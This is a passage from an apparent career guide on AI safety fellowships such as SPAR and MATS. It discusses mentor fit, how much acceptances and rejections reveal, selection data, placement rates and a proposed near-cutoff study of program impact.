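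Bailey learned more from comparing the tasks than from either disappointing project. If Bailey had stopped after MATS, the conclusion might have been "I can't do AI safety research", when the problem was interpretability research in particular.

Other mismatches involve time or style. One fellow in winter 2023–24 met a remote mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end. Another realized too late that their mentor wanted code and no discussion of the wider purpose. In the 2024 alumni survey, the mentors who added less value generally had little time or little mentoring experience. A very good mentor can also mislead a participant by choosing every experiment and catching every error, because the participant then finishes with a strong paper and overestimates their own judgment.

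### Choosing between them with a full-time job

The engineer with ten spare hours a week would get about a dozen weekly meetings from either program. A SPAR mentee would bring ten hours of work to each meeting and a MATS fellow forty, so the fellow would try and discard many more ideas that fail. The fellow would also work alongside other researchers much more than a remote project allows. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni called their peers a significant or the most valuable part of MATS, compared with 72% for mentorship.

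SPAR is still the better first test for an engineer who doesn't know whether they like research, because they can keep their job if they find they don't. MATS recommends SPAR as a way to gain research experience. The main weakness of testing fit in the evenings is that tiredness can look like lack of interest. The engineer could correct for this by taking a week of leave mid-project to work on the research.

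MATS makes more sense for someone who already knows they enjoy research and wants to find out whether they can do it full-time, or who needs a reference from an established researcher. Leaving an engineering job can mean giving up pay and chances to build technical skills. One alumnus thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer in their previous job, where the technical problems were harder.

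### Before accepting, and halfway through

Before accepting an offer, a participant can ask the mentor:

- How many hours a week will you have for me, and how many other people will you supervise?
- Can I run an experiment in the first week, or do we still have to define the project?
- Who will choose the experiments in the second month?
- What result would make you drop this project?
- If the results are negative, what would you need to see from me to recommend me for a job?

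An imperfect answer doesn't have to rule out the project. For example, if the mentor plans to choose every experiment, the participant at least knows the project will mainly test execution. A former mentee can say whether the mentor's estimate of their own availability is realistic.

SPAR's midterm report and the MATS research plan are good times to check progress. Participants can count how many of their last three experiments they proposed themselves, and find one thing they changed because of criticism. They can also check how long they took to start again after their last bad result. It's normal to be frustrated for two days, but avoiding the project for two weeks is a warning sign.

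If the signs are bad, the participant should ask to spend a week or two on a different kind of task, such as a smaller question or some engineering, before blaming themselves. If the work then goes better, the original assignment was probably at least part of the problem. If they also put off the new task, despite having enough information and help, that is stronger evidence that they don't want to do this kind of work. The mentor can help them judge their ability, and a useful question is "Would you take me on for another project, and what would you want me to do differently?"

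## How much an acceptance, a rejection or a placement rate tells you

Most people who apply to SPAR or MATS get a rejection email and never get a mentor they can ask for an opinion. Some treat the rejection as a judgment of their ability. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) mentions a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar program turned them down.

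### What a rejection measures

A program with few places has to turn away most of the people who would have done well in it. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS, 600 reached the final stage and about 120 got offers. Suppose half of the 2,200 would do well in research, and the selectors are fairly good at picking them out. The result might look like this:

| Outcome | Would do well | Would not | Share who would do well |
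|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected early | 605 | 990 | 38% |
| Rejected in the final stage | 385 | 99 | 80% |
| Offered a place | 110 | 11 | 91% |

Only the approximate group sizes in this example are real. An applicant who started with a 50% chance of doing well should lower that estimate somewhat after an early rejection. After a final-stage rejection, they should be more confident than before they applied, because reaching that stage is stronger evidence for them than missing one of the 120 offers is against them. If the selectors are worse at judging applicants than the example assumes, all three percentages move closer to 50%.

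Some evidence suggests that early judgments of researchers are unreliable. LawrenceC published an anonymous senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when the researcher met them. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, on a ten-point scale, then rated how promising they seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest current ratings had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

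The researcher guessed the original ratings years later, already knowing how people's careers had gone, which probably made the first impressions look more accurate than they were. But a selector learns less from one meeting than from an application with a work test, and some of the 60 people may have improved. An applicant has reason to discount an early judgment whether the selector was wrong or the applicant has since improved.

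### The MATS selection data

More detailed figures for MATS come from an unsigned analysis of its applications and mentor ratings, dated May 10, 2026, which is also the source of the applicant counts above. The analysis's origin is uncertain, because it is not on MATS's website and MATS doesn't appear to have announced it. Its summaries also sometimes contradict its tables, so its figures are best treated as supporting evidence.

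One of its reports, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Together, information such as education, coding scores and reviewers' judgments accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in another and 26% in a third. (The figure in the report's summary is less than 25%.) Even in the cohort with the highest figure, about two-thirds of the variation came from something else, such as the project, the mentor or how generously the mentor rated people. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and in groups that small some of the apparent fit is due to chance.

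These figures cover only people MATS admitted, because mentors can't rate someone they never supervised. Applications probably predict more across the whole pool, which includes people with little relevant skill. Another report, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, illustrates the effect for applicants in empirical research. If you picked at random one applicant whom a mentor's stream had ranked and one whom no stream had, the ranked applicant had the higher application score 82% of the time. Among applicants who reached the final stage, the figure was 68%.

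The same problem affects the coding test result. In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, applicants who got in usually had higher coding scores than those who didn't, but the scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings (-0.11, -0.18 and 0.02). Coding ability may still matter for research, because few low scorers got in, and those who did probably had other strengths that made up for it. The data can't show how the low scorers MATS rejected would have done.

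### Rejections that say little about ability

Two similar programs can reach different decisions about the same applicant. The mentee whose SPAR rejection turned out to be a misunderstanding also spent 22 hours applying to MATS, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. MATS asked for one work test and did not make an offer, but Astra did. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek writes that MATS and Astra look alike but may want different kinds of applicants. Żurek also finds that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that reviewers facing thousands of applications have very little time for each.

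Admission standards also change. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Someone rejected in 2025 might have been accepted in 2022 with the same application.

Rejection emails rarely explain why an applicant was turned down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collects letters from more than 20 organizations and divides rejected applicants into four groups: near-misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track, and long shots. Many organizations send all four groups the same letter. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and SPAR has a separate one for applicants in the top 10%. When the letter is generic, the stage an applicant reached is usually the best clue to how close they came.

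Returning applicants tend to do better than first-timers. In the summer 2026 MATS data, 15.2% of returning applicants were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Much of this gap may be self-selection, because people who came close or have since improved are more likely to apply again. An applicant who has done nothing new since the last rejection can't count on the same advantage.

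### What a placement rate leaves out

A program's placement rate describes the people it accepted and doesn't by itself show how much the program helped them. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked how 17 programs support claims about their effects and published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 as *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their figures, and none had said in advance which outcomes it would measure.

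A program can have a higher placement rate than another and still add fewer people to AI safety. Suppose one program admits 100 people who have already published research. Eighteen months later, 80 of them work in AI safety, but 76 would have done so without the program, so it added four people to the field. A second program admits 100 newcomers. After the same period, 30 of them work in AI safety, but only 10 would have done so otherwise, so it added 20.

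An applicant who gets into the first program can still use the 80% as a rough forecast of their own chances, but not as a reason to attend. The 76% would be far more useful to someone who narrowly missed a place, since it suggests that their prospects are almost as good as those of the people who got in. No program publishes that number because none has measured it.

Funders also want to know whether somebody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. If that is true for three of the four people the first program added, the field has gained one researcher. Thomas-Walters found nothing published on this by any of the 17 programs and suggests asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

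The audit does point to one sign of selection at MATS. In its 2024 alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That seems likely for some of them, though willingness to work unpaid doesn't guarantee a job.

MATS's rate isn't a reliable estimate for other programs. Żurek doubts that much more than 80% of participants in the more advanced fellowships stay in AI safety, and expects the share to be lower for short or remote programs.

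### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a study that programs could run with data they already have. A program would use its past application scores to find the people just above and just below the cutoff. These two groups should be about equally able, but only one took part. The program would then look up how many in each group work full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. Most of this information is on LinkedIn and in conference papers, so the study doesn't depend on survey responses.

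The full version, called a regression discontinuity design, also accounts for the tendency of people with higher scores to do a little better anyway. It fits a line relating outcomes to scores on each side of the cutoff, then measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

The main difficulty is small samples. Suppose a program compares 30 applicants it narrowly admitted with 30 it narrowly rejected, and finds that 18 of the admitted group now work in AI safety, compared with 15 of the rejected group. The difference is 10 percentage points, give or take about 25, so the program might have helped a great deal or done slight harm. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group, or about 13 cohorts of this size. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling data from several programs, which would give a better estimate for fellowships in general but not for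 any one of them.

The scores also need careful interpretation. One commenter, who hires technical staff in industry, describes a hiring round that failed because the interviewers disagreed about what makes a strong candidate and their combined score hid the disagreement. Another says their program, ML4Good, sometimes admits everyone above a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places, though they still expect little difference between the last applicant admitted and the first rejected.

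Applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects may also join another fellowship. If many of them go to Astra, the study measures the benefit of MATS over Astra rather than over no fellowship. That comparison is right for an applicant with both options, but a funder who used it to decide whether to pay for fellowships at all would underestimate their value.

Even a large study would measure only the program's effect on applicants near the admissions cutoff. The result could help MATS decide whether to admit 20 more people, but MATS would learn little about what the program does for its strongest fellows, because nobody comparable was rejected.

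### What the programs say in reply

Ryan Kidd of MATS responded that the program's main goal is to get people into AI safety careers faster, and that it deliberately selects the strongest applicants. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters agreed that speed is valuable and said a program can easily compare how long admitted applicants and those who narrowly missed admission took to find their first job.

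Kidd also argues that people with a better option, such as a job at METR, would presumably take it instead of MATS. This is good evidence that most fellows didn't have such an offer when they started, but it doesn't show that they would still have had none a year later if they hadn't done MATS.

A commenter raised the idea of admitting some of the best applicants by lottery, which would give a much cleaner comparison. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and that the most important results, such as new organizations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd, who expects AGI within a few years, considers that a long wait. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to the near-miss study, which leaves admissions unchanged and can use cohorts that finished more than 18 months ago.

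Other commenters pointed out that selection can be useful because an employer with little time to recruit can start with people a competitive program has already chosen. Thomas-Walters accepted that this saves effort even if the program places nobody who wouldn't have found a job anyway. MATS alumni seem to value having been selected too. In the opt-in 2025 survey reported in *Where do MATS alumni go*, part of the unsigned analysis, 32 of the 123 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The accompanying text ranks connections and the résumé above skills, but the table puts skills first.

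The hardest objection to settle is that a few exceptional participants may account for most of a program's value. The ML4Good commenter estimates that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replies that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both claims can be true, and a program can still change what a very able person does. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the organization he founded, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. A placement rate would count him the same as any other participant who got a job.

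Much of the best evidence may be private for now. Kidd says Coefficient Giving, a major funder of these programs, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. ML4Good has published its own assessment and plans to follow up with rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### What research programs don't test

Someone can do badly in all of these programs and still be useful to AI safety. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage was now generalists rather than researchers, meaning people who can run programs and organizations, recruit staff and get projects finished. Kairos has an interest in this claim because it runs a residency for generalists and is hiring them itself, but Żurek's review reached a similar conclusion, partly from unpublished data and interviews. Many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, and employers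 find almost none of them suitable.

Junior research has become crowded. Żurek reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026, about as many as BlueDot estimates work full-time in the whole field. Some people will complete more than one fellowship, but there still won't be a research job for everyone, so failing to find one within a few months is weak evidence of poor ability.

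A research project shows little about whether someone can do a generalist's work, such as managing a budget, settling a dispute between colleagues or persuading a busy expert to give a talk. Organizing a local hackathon site, as Jose Gelves did in Bogotá, is a better test and takes weeks instead of months. A longer option is MATS's Founding & Field-Building track, which first ran in autumn 2026. People who like helping researchers more than doing research could also consider research management, which Żurek says is particularly hard to hire for and doesn't require being a great researcher.

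Disliking research is not evidence of a talent for operations. Someone who missed deadlines because they found the experiments dull should test whether they meet deadlines when organizing an event.

### How to update on a result

An acceptance from a very selective program is good evidence that you can do the work, and employers will probably agree, but it is no evidence that you will enjoy it. It helps to keep the stopping criteria you wrote before applying, because it will be harder to admit that you dislike the job after beating 17 other people to a place.

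After a rejection, it helps to find out which stage you reached. If it was the last one, you could apply to similar programs now and to the same one next time. If it was the first, it's better to ask someone in the field to read your application, and to finish a small public project before applying again. Several early rejections are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than they seem if every program saw the same résumé and the same weak answer. If a better application and a new project make no difference, it makes sense to try another kind of role.

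If you disliked a project, it makes sense to try changing the topic, the daily tasks or the mentor before giving up research, as Jay Bailey did in moving from interpretability to evaluations. Disliking two projects on different topics, with different mentors, is a much better reason to give up.

A mentor's offer to supervise you again or recommend you for a job counts for more than a compliment on the paper, because the mentor puts their time or reputation behind it. Praise also counts for more when it is for decisions you made. It also matters whether you would start another project next week if nobody were going to read it.
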